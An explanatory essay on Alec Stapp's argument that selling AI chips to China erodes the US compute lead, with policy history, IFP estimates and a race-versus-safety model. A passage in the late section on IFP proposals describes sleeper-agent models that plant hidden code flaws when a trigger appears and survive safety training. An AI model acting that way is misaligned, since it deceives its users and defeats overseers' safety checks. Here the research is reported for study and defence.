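# Alec Stapp on the US–China AI race, and the critics of race rhetoric

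## Who Alec Stapp is and what he has said about China and AI

Alec Stapp is an American policy analyst and the co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. He holds that the United States is ahead of China in artificial intelligence mainly because it has more computing power, and that selling China advanced AI chips gives up that lead. Much of Washington's foreign policy world agrees with him, and many of those people describe AI as a race that one country wins and the other loses. Critics of this framing reply that it discourages caution about a dangerous technology and makes it harder for the two governments to cooperate. They usually criticize the wider view rather than Stapp himself, who has made only a few short statements on the subject.

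Stapp worked on general technology policy before he joined the chip debate. According to IFP, before founding the organisation he was director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, and held fellowships at the International Center for Law and Economics, the Niskanen Center and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Arizona and a master's in economics from George Mason. IFP calls itself non-partisan and works with politicians of both parties. It aims to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress and to influence its direction. It produces papers and proposals on biotechnology, infrastructure, high-skilled immigration, science funding and emerging technology, including AI.

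### Chips and computing power

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a model such as GPT or Claude and running it for users both consist of such calculations. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, and the resulting computing power is usually called "compute".

Three properties of a chip come up repeatedly in the policy argument. Processing power is the number of calculations it can do per second. Interconnect speed is how fast it can exchange data with other chips, which matters because a large model has to be spread over many of them. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch data from its own memory, which matters most when a finished model is answering questions. A manufacturer can reduce one of these while leaving the others nearly unchanged, and this has shaped much of US chip policy.

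For a whole country, the sum is simple. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defines national compute as the stock of AI processors, each weighted by its effectiveness. If a country has n₁ chips of power p₁, n₂ chips of power p₂ and so on, its total is

C = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

and the American compute advantage is the US total divided by the Chinese one. AI Frontiers puts that ratio at roughly 10 to 1. So does Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which credits better chips, greater access to manufacturing and the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Microsoft spend on data centres.

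RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It still judged the United States to have the more important advantage, because benchmarks compare individual models and don't measure how much AI each country can put to work. A country with more chips in total can run more experiments, serve more customers and keep more copies of a model busy at once. On this view, a country can have a large lead in everything benchmarks are supposed to represent even when its rival's models score just as well.

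### How US chip policy moved

The United States has tightened its export controls on advanced semiconductors since 2018. These controls either forbid a sale abroad or require the seller to get a licence first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, their stated aims are to restrict China's access to the technology and its ability to make advanced chips, and to limit the computing and AI applications that depend on those chips.

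The rules that matter most for AI date from 7 October 2022. They barred the sale to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, the purpose was to stop China from gathering the huge numbers of chips needed to develop and run AI at scale. The rules based the limit on processing power and interconnect speed. Gregory Allen explained in written testimony to the House science committee that Nvidia promptly designed the H800, a degraded version of its H100, to stay under that limit.

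In mid-April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, and for any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth. Sales stopped. Three months later the administration changed course, and Nvidia told investors that it expected to resume shipments "soon", according to *NVIDIA's H20 chip sales to China set to resume* (2025), a note on an investors' news site. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that at the end of August the company was still unsure whether it could sell in China, a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued at $50 billion.

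A much larger step came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that American customers were by then installing. Trump said the deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. On the same day, the Justice Department made public a guilty plea in a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

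Carroll (2025), in *Trump's Nvidia move could help China win the AI war, analysts say*, collected the reactions. Nvidia called the arrangement a "thoughtful balance". Nearly every policy analyst in the article thought it was a serious mistake, and a bipartisan group of senators was already promoting the SAFE Chips Act, which would ban exports of such chips to China for 30 months. Beijing was also unenthusiastic, and the Financial Times reported that it planned to ration the H200 and make buyers explain why they could not use a Chinese chip.

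The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a licensing rule on 13 January 2026. It covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an exporter must certify that its customers have sufficient security procedures, that supply in the United States is sufficient, and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from American buyers. A third party must also test the product in the United States before it ships. The supply condition addresses the common complaint that every chip sent to China is one an American company goes without, but not the other complaint, that the sales increase China's total number of chips.

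The rule did not settle the debate over chip exports. In February, Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, that H200 sales would help Chinese firms with their compute shortage in the short term without weakening China's drive to build its own chips. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a batch of export control bills, and the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling and diversion, was also moving through Congress (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). In May the Commerce Department admitted that by suspending a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, it had left Chinese firms able to buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish think tank, cited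 this as part of a pattern of confusion.

By late November 2026, US policy was moving towards tighter chip controls. A Washington Examiner editorial, listed by RealClearPolitics as *Congress Must Hold Lutnick To the New China Chip Rule* (2026), urged Congress to make sure that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforced new controls he had resisted. A controversy over Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed had angered both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that a stricter law might win a veto-proof majority. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, was pressing the administration about smuggling and remote access, where a Chinese user rents time on chips in another country. The policy that let H200s into China has few defenders left in Congress, but it is harder to establish how many are reaching Chinese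 buyers under licence as of December 2026.

### What Stapp has said

Stapp responded to the H200 announcement within a day, writing on X, "Massive own goal to export these AI chips to China." He said the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, until then the strongest chip approved for export. He argued, "Our compute advantage is the main thing keeping us ahead of China in AI," and asked why the country would throw that away.

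The post makes a factual claim, a causal claim and a judgment. The factual claim, "6x", is correct for processing power but not for every property of the two chips. The H20 was comparatively strong in memory bandwidth, which is why the April 2025 licence requirement specifically mentioned it. So "6x" is a fair guide to the H200's advantage in training a model but probably overstates its advantage in running one.

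A made-up example shows why the multiple matters to him. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If China buys a batch of H200s worth 5 units, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. The same number of H20s, at a sixth of the power, would leave it at about 9.2 to 1. If the H200s would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the ratio drops only a little further, to about 6.3 to 1. China starts with so much less compute that its gain changes the ratio far more than America's loss does, so Stapp's worry applies even if the supply condition in the January rule works perfectly. It does depend on how many chips are sold, and his post gives no figure. His colleagues at IFP produced its estimates of how far sales would shrink the lead.

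The boldest part of Stapp's post is its causal claim that compute is the main American advantage, for which he offered no argument there. Others quoted alongside him gave reasons that support it. Rush Doshi, a Georgetown professor and former National Security Council official, pointed out that China already has the edge in electrical power and engineers, so giving up chips would mean giving up the factor that offsets them. Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology, said the H200 would outperform anything China could make until 2028.

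Stapp used milder language than the people around him. Doshi called the decision "possibly decisive in the AI race". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote of trying "to win a race" against a competitor who ignores the rules, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wrote of an AI race with "Communist China". The phrase "win the AI war" comes from Carroll's headline, not from Stapp. His post does not contain the words "race" or "win", and it does not mention the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He wrote of being "ahead" and of an own goal, which in football is a goal scored against one's own team. These terms describe a contest, but not necessarily one that ends, and nothing in the post commits Stapp to the idea that whoever reaches some level of AI first has won for good. The post also does not discuss what China would do with a lead, whether anyone should pause AI development,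 or AI safety, meaning the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, whether through misuse or through systems that escape human control.

On 27 June 2025, before the H200 was under discussion, Stapp gave a 51-minute podcast interview titled *How Washington Really Works* (2025). The producers promised listeners an account of "How the U.S. is winning the global AI competition" and of what could derail the lead, but that wording is theirs, not Stapp's. The running order gives about three minutes to what America is doing right in AI and about four to US–China relations and "cultural similarities". Stapp was billed as having travelled extensively in both countries. The rest of the interview covered research funding, the national debt, immigration, solar and nuclear power, and shipbuilding. At that point AI competition was one item in a broad programme for American growth.

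His publications point the same way. In August 2026, Stapp's author page at IFP listed twelve papers, the latest from November 2024. Five are about infrastructure, mainly environmental review and building permits, and four are about biosecurity. None is about AI chips, and none has AI in its title. Two papers from 2022 come closest to national rivalry. *Why SpaceX Is an Underrated Strategic National Asset for the U.S.* appeared on 4 March, seven months before the first big chip controls, and its title already presents a private technology company as a matter of national strategy. *The Case for High-Skilled Immigration Reform* appeared on 26 August. Neither title mentions China, so they are weak evidence that he had a settled view of the rivalry before the chip debate began.

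The biosecurity papers may be more relevant to the argument over caution. In January 2024 Stapp called for better federal oversight of biotech laboratories, and a few months earlier he had answered a White House request for advice on research with dangerous pathogens. He is willing to regulate a promising technology when he thinks it could cause a catastrophe. He has not said in any of these papers whether he would do the same for AI, or how much of the American lead he would give up to do it.

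## The case for keeping a lead in computing power

Stapp's H200 post gives a conclusion and one reason for it. Spelled out, the argument behind it has five premises:

1. AI will shape military and economic power.
2. What a country can do with AI depends on its compute.
3. China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own.
4. Selling American chips to China therefore narrows the gap in compute.
5. A narrower gap is bad because of what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with AI.

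Stapp states the second premise strongly, calling compute the main thing keeping America ahead. The fourth premise is the point of his complaint. His IFP colleagues supply most of the evidence for the third, and the first and fifth come mainly from allies outside IFP.

### AI and national power

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, used recent wars to argue the military half of the first premise. He pointed to Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders and to Ukraine's drone attack on aircraft deep inside Russia, but did not try to measure how much AI contributed to either. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has more direct evidence: the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese models, including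 DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Council on Foreign Relations cites research showing that the Chinese military is also trying to get Nvidia chips. For the economic half, Anthropic expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would spread to other industries.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that the strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, is close. If it is, delaying China by a few years could let American firms get there first and gain a permanent advantage. If it isn't, the controls shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market for little benefit. Brookings judged in February that AI progress had levelled off.

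That judgment now looks wrong. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Mythos Preview is not superintelligence, but such a large jump shows that progress has not plateaued. Anthropic expects progress to speed up further as developers increasingly use AI to build new models.

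Stapp's position doesn't depend on AI reaching superintelligence. A model that finds security flaws in an enemy's power grid is worth having first even if nothing more powerful ever follows. But Brookings is right that lost chip sales should count for more if the stakes are more ordinary.

### How much depends on compute

The demand for compute is growing very fast. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Developers also need compute for work other than training, and OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, according to Phillips-Robins (2025) in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*. Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments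 of advanced chips are the problem."

DeepSeek still built excellent models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The shortage had a clearer effect on companies' ability to serve customers. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Chatham House goes further and calls the focus on hardware outdated. Developers can get more from the same chips through better algorithms, and a country may gain more by spreading modest models through its economy than by owning the best one.

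Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which themselves use compute. It also argues that Chinese labs stayed close partly by getting around the controls, through smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and "distillation". Distillation here means collecting an American model's answers through thousands of fake accounts and training their own models on them. If Anthropic is right, the small gap in model quality is partly a result of evading the controls, which makes it weaker evidence about how much compute matters.

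A rough test of this began in November 2026, when Washington and the American labs moved against all three workarounds at once, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper limit. These are early forecasts, but they are consistent with the longer lead that Stapp's premise predicts.

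The scarce input may instead be electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's huge power buildout could help it narrow the gap. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that power is now the main bottleneck and that China has computing capacity to spare. ITIF puts China's share of world capacity at about a quarter and the United States' share at 44%. That would make the American lead less than 2 to 1, so the figures probably include many data centres without modern AI chips. AI Frontiers found reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may sit unused, but it also found that many of the country's medium-sized data centres seem too unstable to serve AI models at scale.

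### What China can make

China's chips are worse than America's, and it makes far fewer of them. IFP's report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) compared the H200 with Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. The H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to match it until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

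The difference in production is much larger. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an earlier report on the B30A, converts all chips into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's flagship. It projected that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000.

The main cause is that China lacks the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories therefore use an older process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China is also short of the high-bandwidth memory that every leading AI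 chip needs.

McGuire, who supports the controls, tested the conclusion with assumptions that favour Huawei. He doubled the highest public estimates of its 2025 output and assumed production would then grow quickly. Under those assumptions, Huawei would still make only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Later evidence mostly agrees. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, matching McGuire's 4%. They noted that Huawei had just brought its plans forward, so IFP's date of late 2027 may be too late, but they still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about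 China’s compute gap*. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, so cheap electricity evidently doesn't make up for weak chips. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

The best evidence on the other side is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Brookings reported in its February commentary that Zhipu had relied entirely on domestic chips for GLM-5, and that the model's coding abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's tools. Both IFP reports had described Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, but Zhipu evidently managed with Huawei's Ascend chips. One good model doesn't show that Huawei can make enough chips, or that its chips are good for training the largest models.

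GLM-5 is relevant to the common objection that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. ITIF argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win. Rene Haas, head of chip designer Arm, says restrictions "force other ecosystems to grow up", according to Tom's Hardware's *ARM CEO joins Nvidia in stance against US export controls*. Zhipu may be an example of this, as a strong developer that has learned to do without Nvidia.

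But controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines have different effects. Controls on the machines have clearly slowed China down. AI Frontiers estimates that with free access to the machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Controls on finished chips may well have given Huawei some extra business and expert users, but Huawei already struggles to make enough chips for its existing customers. Beijing was also committed to self-sufficiency long before the controls. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without a comparable American ban to provoke it.

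### What sales would do to the lead

IFP bases its estimates on simple arithmetic about chips produced in a single year. In the Blackwell report, American buyers get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and partner countries get the rest. If no chips are exported or smuggled to China, the United States gets about 5.17 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and China has the 167,000 that its own companies make, an American advantage of 31 to 1.

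IFP estimates that smuggling at the 2024 rate would bring China another 276,000 chips and cut the ratio to under 12 to 1. That would erase more than half of the US lead in new compute, even if no chip sales were licensed. The table shows the US advantage at different levels of B30A sales. The middle column assumes that factories can expand to meet Chinese demand, and the last column assumes that they cannot.

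| Institute for Progress scenario for 2026 | Output can grow | Output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys heavily from all US chip companies | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

Khan and colleagues adapted this method for the H200. They rated the chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, though the speeds in their appendix give a ratio closer to 6.7. They estimated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build a training supercomputer as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. They therefore assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios, get 70% as much computing power, and keep smuggling some Blackwells.

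Their results also depend on a technical question. Blackwell chips can calculate with numbers stored in only four bits, which makes the B300 three times as fast as it is with eight. Hopper chips can't go below eight. If American labs stay with eight bits, the US advantage without exports or smuggling is 21 to 1, and unlimited H200 sales cut it to somewhere between 4.0 and 1.3. If they learn to use four bits widely, it starts at 49 and falls to between 6.7 and 2.1. (The report's summary merges the two results into a single range of 6.7 to 1.2.)

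Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, attributes a different estimate to IFP, in which the US lead would fall from more than 10 to 1 to between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1 if China buys over two million chips. He describes this as installed compute, which would include chips from earlier years, while IFP's published ratios count only 2026 production, so the starting figures are not directly comparable. By either measure, unlimited sales would remove most of the lead.

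The source of the exported chips also matters. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, and China then buys 2. If the 2 units are additional, the result is 10 against 3, or 3.3 to 1. If they would otherwise have gone to American buyers, it is 8 against 3, or 2.7 to 1. The loss can be greater still, because factory capacity used to make older chips for China can't be used to make better ones. The Institute for Progress report *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that each newly made H200 deprives American customers of Blackwells with 1.7 times its processing power. In the example, that leaves 6.6 against 3, or 2.2 to 1. The report found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would leave American buyers with fewer chips, but strong evidence that making new ones would.

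The January rule caps U.S. chip exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers, which IFP thinks could allow up to a million chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that 900,000 would equal about two years of Chinese production. A few hundred thousand would matter much less, and Phillips-Robins expects many of them to replace chips that Chinese firms now smuggle or rent. According to Feith, none of the chips approved under the rule had reached China by April.

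Smuggling and renting chips abroad may matter more than licensed sales. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in chips equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to South China Morning Post figures relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), renting chips abroad will give Chinese firms the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By IFP's estimates, this year's rented capacity exceeds Huawei's annual output.

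This is the strongest evidence for Chatham House's view that export controls will largely fail to hold China back. Supporters set a lower standard for success. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls the policy a "speed bump", meant to slow China rather than stop it. By that standard the controls have worked, since China has much less compute than it would have if it could buy freely. But banning sales while tolerating rentals protects only part of the lead.

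### Whether sales keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales to China believe that selling is a better way to stay ahead. ITIF argues that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use CUDA, its programming platform, and will find it costly to switch to Huawei's. It also argues that the sales would give Nvidia money for research that would otherwise go to Huawei. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has similarly argued for spreading an American "tech stack" of chips and models. A Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing the sales described the aim as keeping China "addicted" to American technology.

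In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, the blogger thezvi replied that developers can move models between different makers' chips with only a modest loss of efficiency. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Chinese companies would also use their Nvidia chips to run Chinese models, so selling them the chips would strengthen competitors to American models.

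Beijing's behaviour is a bigger problem for the dependence argument. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe a debate inside China about whether to buy H200s or rely on domestic chips, so Chinese commentators are aware of the trade-off. ITIF itself notes that China told its firms to stop buying Nvidia products in September 2025, soon after Washington approved the H20. A government willing to do that is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips. It can import enough chips to cover its shortage and reserve part of the market for Huawei.

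The case for limited sales as a bargaining tool is stronger. Phillips-Robins suggests approving small batches of chips and holding back the next until Beijing makes progress on something Washington wants, such as rare earth shipments. AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can already make and capping their number to preserve a fixed American advantage. Both proposals rest on the view that a lead in compute is valuable but does not have to be as large as possible. Stapp has not said how large a lead he thinks is enough.

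### What the CCP would do with AI

Without the fifth premise, the argument shows only that the United States can keep China behind. Anthropic gives the fullest reasons for doing so. The company has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese labs for customers, and in its paper it asks the government to restrict their access to chips, punish their distillation and promote American AI abroad. This interest is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

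Anthropic's main worry in the paper is repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited what they could do. AI could take over much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities, and to the export of such tools to other autocracies. It also worries about military use and hacking. If a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, Anthropic argues, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

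Anthropic wants policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its good scenario, the United States closes the loopholes, and China doesn't match the abilities of 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models trail by a few months, but the Chinese state puts them to use faster and Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheap, adequate systems. Anthropic also says that the word "race" misleads because it suggests a finish line, which is close to Stapp's own wording.

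Such a lead would do more to protect Americans from hacking than to protect people in China from repression. If American defenders get a model a year before Chinese hackers have its equal, they can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But the Chinese state doesn't need to be first to monitor its own people. It built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with technology far less advanced than today's leading models, and it will still be able to use a model that is two years old. Export controls might make repression slower and more expensive, because fewer chips would limit how many people the state could monitor closely, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

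## Whether a race leaves room for AI safety

A lead over China could also give American developers time to be careful. A company that is a year ahead can spend some months testing a dangerous model, or working out how to control it, and still release it first, while a company that is three weeks ahead can't. Critics of race framing expect that people who see AI as a race won't use a lead this way, because those people see every precaution as lost time and every proposed rule as helping Beijing.

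A country with a large lead could give up less by being cautious, but race framing could still make companies and governments unwilling to be cautious. The forum essay *Regulate or Compete?* concludes that the American lead is big enough for the country to adopt guardrails, even if they reduce innovation somewhat.

Stapp's H200 post gives no safety reason for keeping the lead. His organisation, IFP, does connect the lead to safety in *Preparing for Launch*, an August 2025 essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang. They thank Stapp, among others, for feedback, so he presumably knows the argument, but that doesn't show he agrees with it.

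### What IFP would do with a lead

The essay calls export controls a crucial tool that "can't maintain our advantage forever". Fist and his co-authors think the controls will be a poor use of effort unless the United States uses the resulting lead to steer AI in a better direction.

They use "steering" to mean building defences before attackers get the same abilities. An AI system that finds security flaws can help hackers exploit them or engineers fix them, and who benefits first depends partly on what people choose to build. IFP thinks misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) could well do real harm soon. It estimated that technical research on these problems accounted for about 2% of AI papers and $100 million a year in spending.

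IFP is much less keen on slowing down, and sees a lead as time to build things rather than to wait. It agrees with critics who call licences for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute "brittle, top-down control", and it complains that many proposals for reducing AI risk neglect the harm done by delay. As one example, it lists feasible medical technologies, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year.

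The essay introduces IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of project proposals by different authors. By mid-2026, the collection contained ten proposals on science and seven on security.

An American lead in models is worth little if Chinese intelligence can copy them. Sella Nevo's essay for IFP therefore proposes a national effort to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the most capable states, a standard Nevo calls Security Level 5. Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Level 2 would keep out opportunistic professional hackers but not criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools now and later help build a highly secure data centre, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, so that the country could move to Level 5 quickly if it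 had to.

In IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Evan Miyazono addresses models that behave normally until a specific phrase or circumstance triggers hidden behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to insert hidden weaknesses into the code it wrote only when a trigger was present, such as the year being 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot in which one team tries to plant such behaviour, for example by tampering with training data, and another tries to prevent it.

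In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose adding a second processor to AI chips, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove that a model had passed a safety test, or how much compute went into training it, without revealing the model. They think three years and about $30 million would take the technology far enough for industry to finish it. They also expect that companies could then export chips much more widely, because the hardware could limit what buyers do with them. If that worked, it would weaken the case for a flat ban on selling advanced chips to China.

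In January 2026 IFP called for more proposals, this time listing alignment and control as a separate subject. It suggested AI agents that search other models for hidden goals or monitor them while they run. The clearest successes from the first round were in science, where one proposal inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme. In security, one author had won grants to explore founding a non-profit that would remove a common class of flaws from open-source software.

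Very little of this requires a company to slow down, which probably makes it easier to sell in Washington. Miyazono says there is no known strategy for detecting or preventing sleeper agents. If his testers found one in a leading model anyway, someone would have to decide whether to hold the model back or release it. A lead would matter most for that decision, but his proposal doesn't say who would make it.

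### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects the safety precautions AI teams choose. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

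Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Now suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut its safety further as long as

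s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = min(1, Δ/e).

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.25, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to beat a leader whose safety is 0.4, for a payoff of 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.75, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying to win. At enmity of 1, it gets nothing from the leader's success and would give up all its precautions for a chance of winning, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead.

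Both camps can use this result. At full enmity, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.1 to 0.5, which supports seeking a large lead. Keeping the lead at 0.1 but cutting enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.4. Since safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. If enmity grows faster than the lead, the leader becomes less safe. Export controls could plausibly have either effect, because they slow China down and also antagonise it.

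Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the second team's enters this calculation. If the United States is ahead, American talk of beating China makes the leader less safe in the model only if it makes the Chinese side dread an American victory more. There is a little evidence that such talk matters in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article, cites an American who attended a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. He or she recalled one Chinese participant saying that the US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

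The bigger problem for the claim that a lead over China leaves room for safety is that the second team may be American. Δ is the gap between the top two teams, wherever they are. If two American companies are level and the best Chinese company is a year behind, chip controls don't change Δ, and neither American company has much room for caution. More competitors also raise the risk. At full enmity, with capability and precautions counting equally, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knew anyone's abilities, including its own, the chance with two teams would be 50%, because nobody would know that a rival was close behind.

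A lead (Δ) of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still tie with an equally determined rival that took none. If full precautions delayed a model by 18 months, the nine-month lead that Parekh describes would be a Δ of 0.5. But the 18 months is hypothetical, and the real delay depends on safety problems that researchers haven't solved, so nobody can calculate Δ from a count of chips.

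The model leaves out much of what IFP proposes. In it, precautions only slow a team down, whereas real safety research can reduce that delay, and customers may prefer a more reliable product. Teams in the model also cannot steal each other's work, and there is no government that could require every American company to take the same precautions so that none falls behind the others.

### Competitive pressure on developers

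When Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment. Even if one lab wanted to be responsible, he added, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed all of them to go faster. In *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he discusses races between AI companies and the audits and international rules that the world might need before anyone trains a superintelligent model.

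IFP and Adler agree that competition between American companies discourages precautions. In a submission to the government, IFP (2025) said that American developers were "locked in a race with each other" and would risk falling behind if they paid for enough security to keep out China's best hackers. Nevo likewise writes of a "race to the bottom" on security. IFP wants public money to make up for the effects of this competition, at least in security.

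In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Talk of a race could make it harder to deliberate openly about how to use AI, even if no race existed, and could start one by persuading each side that the other was already racing.

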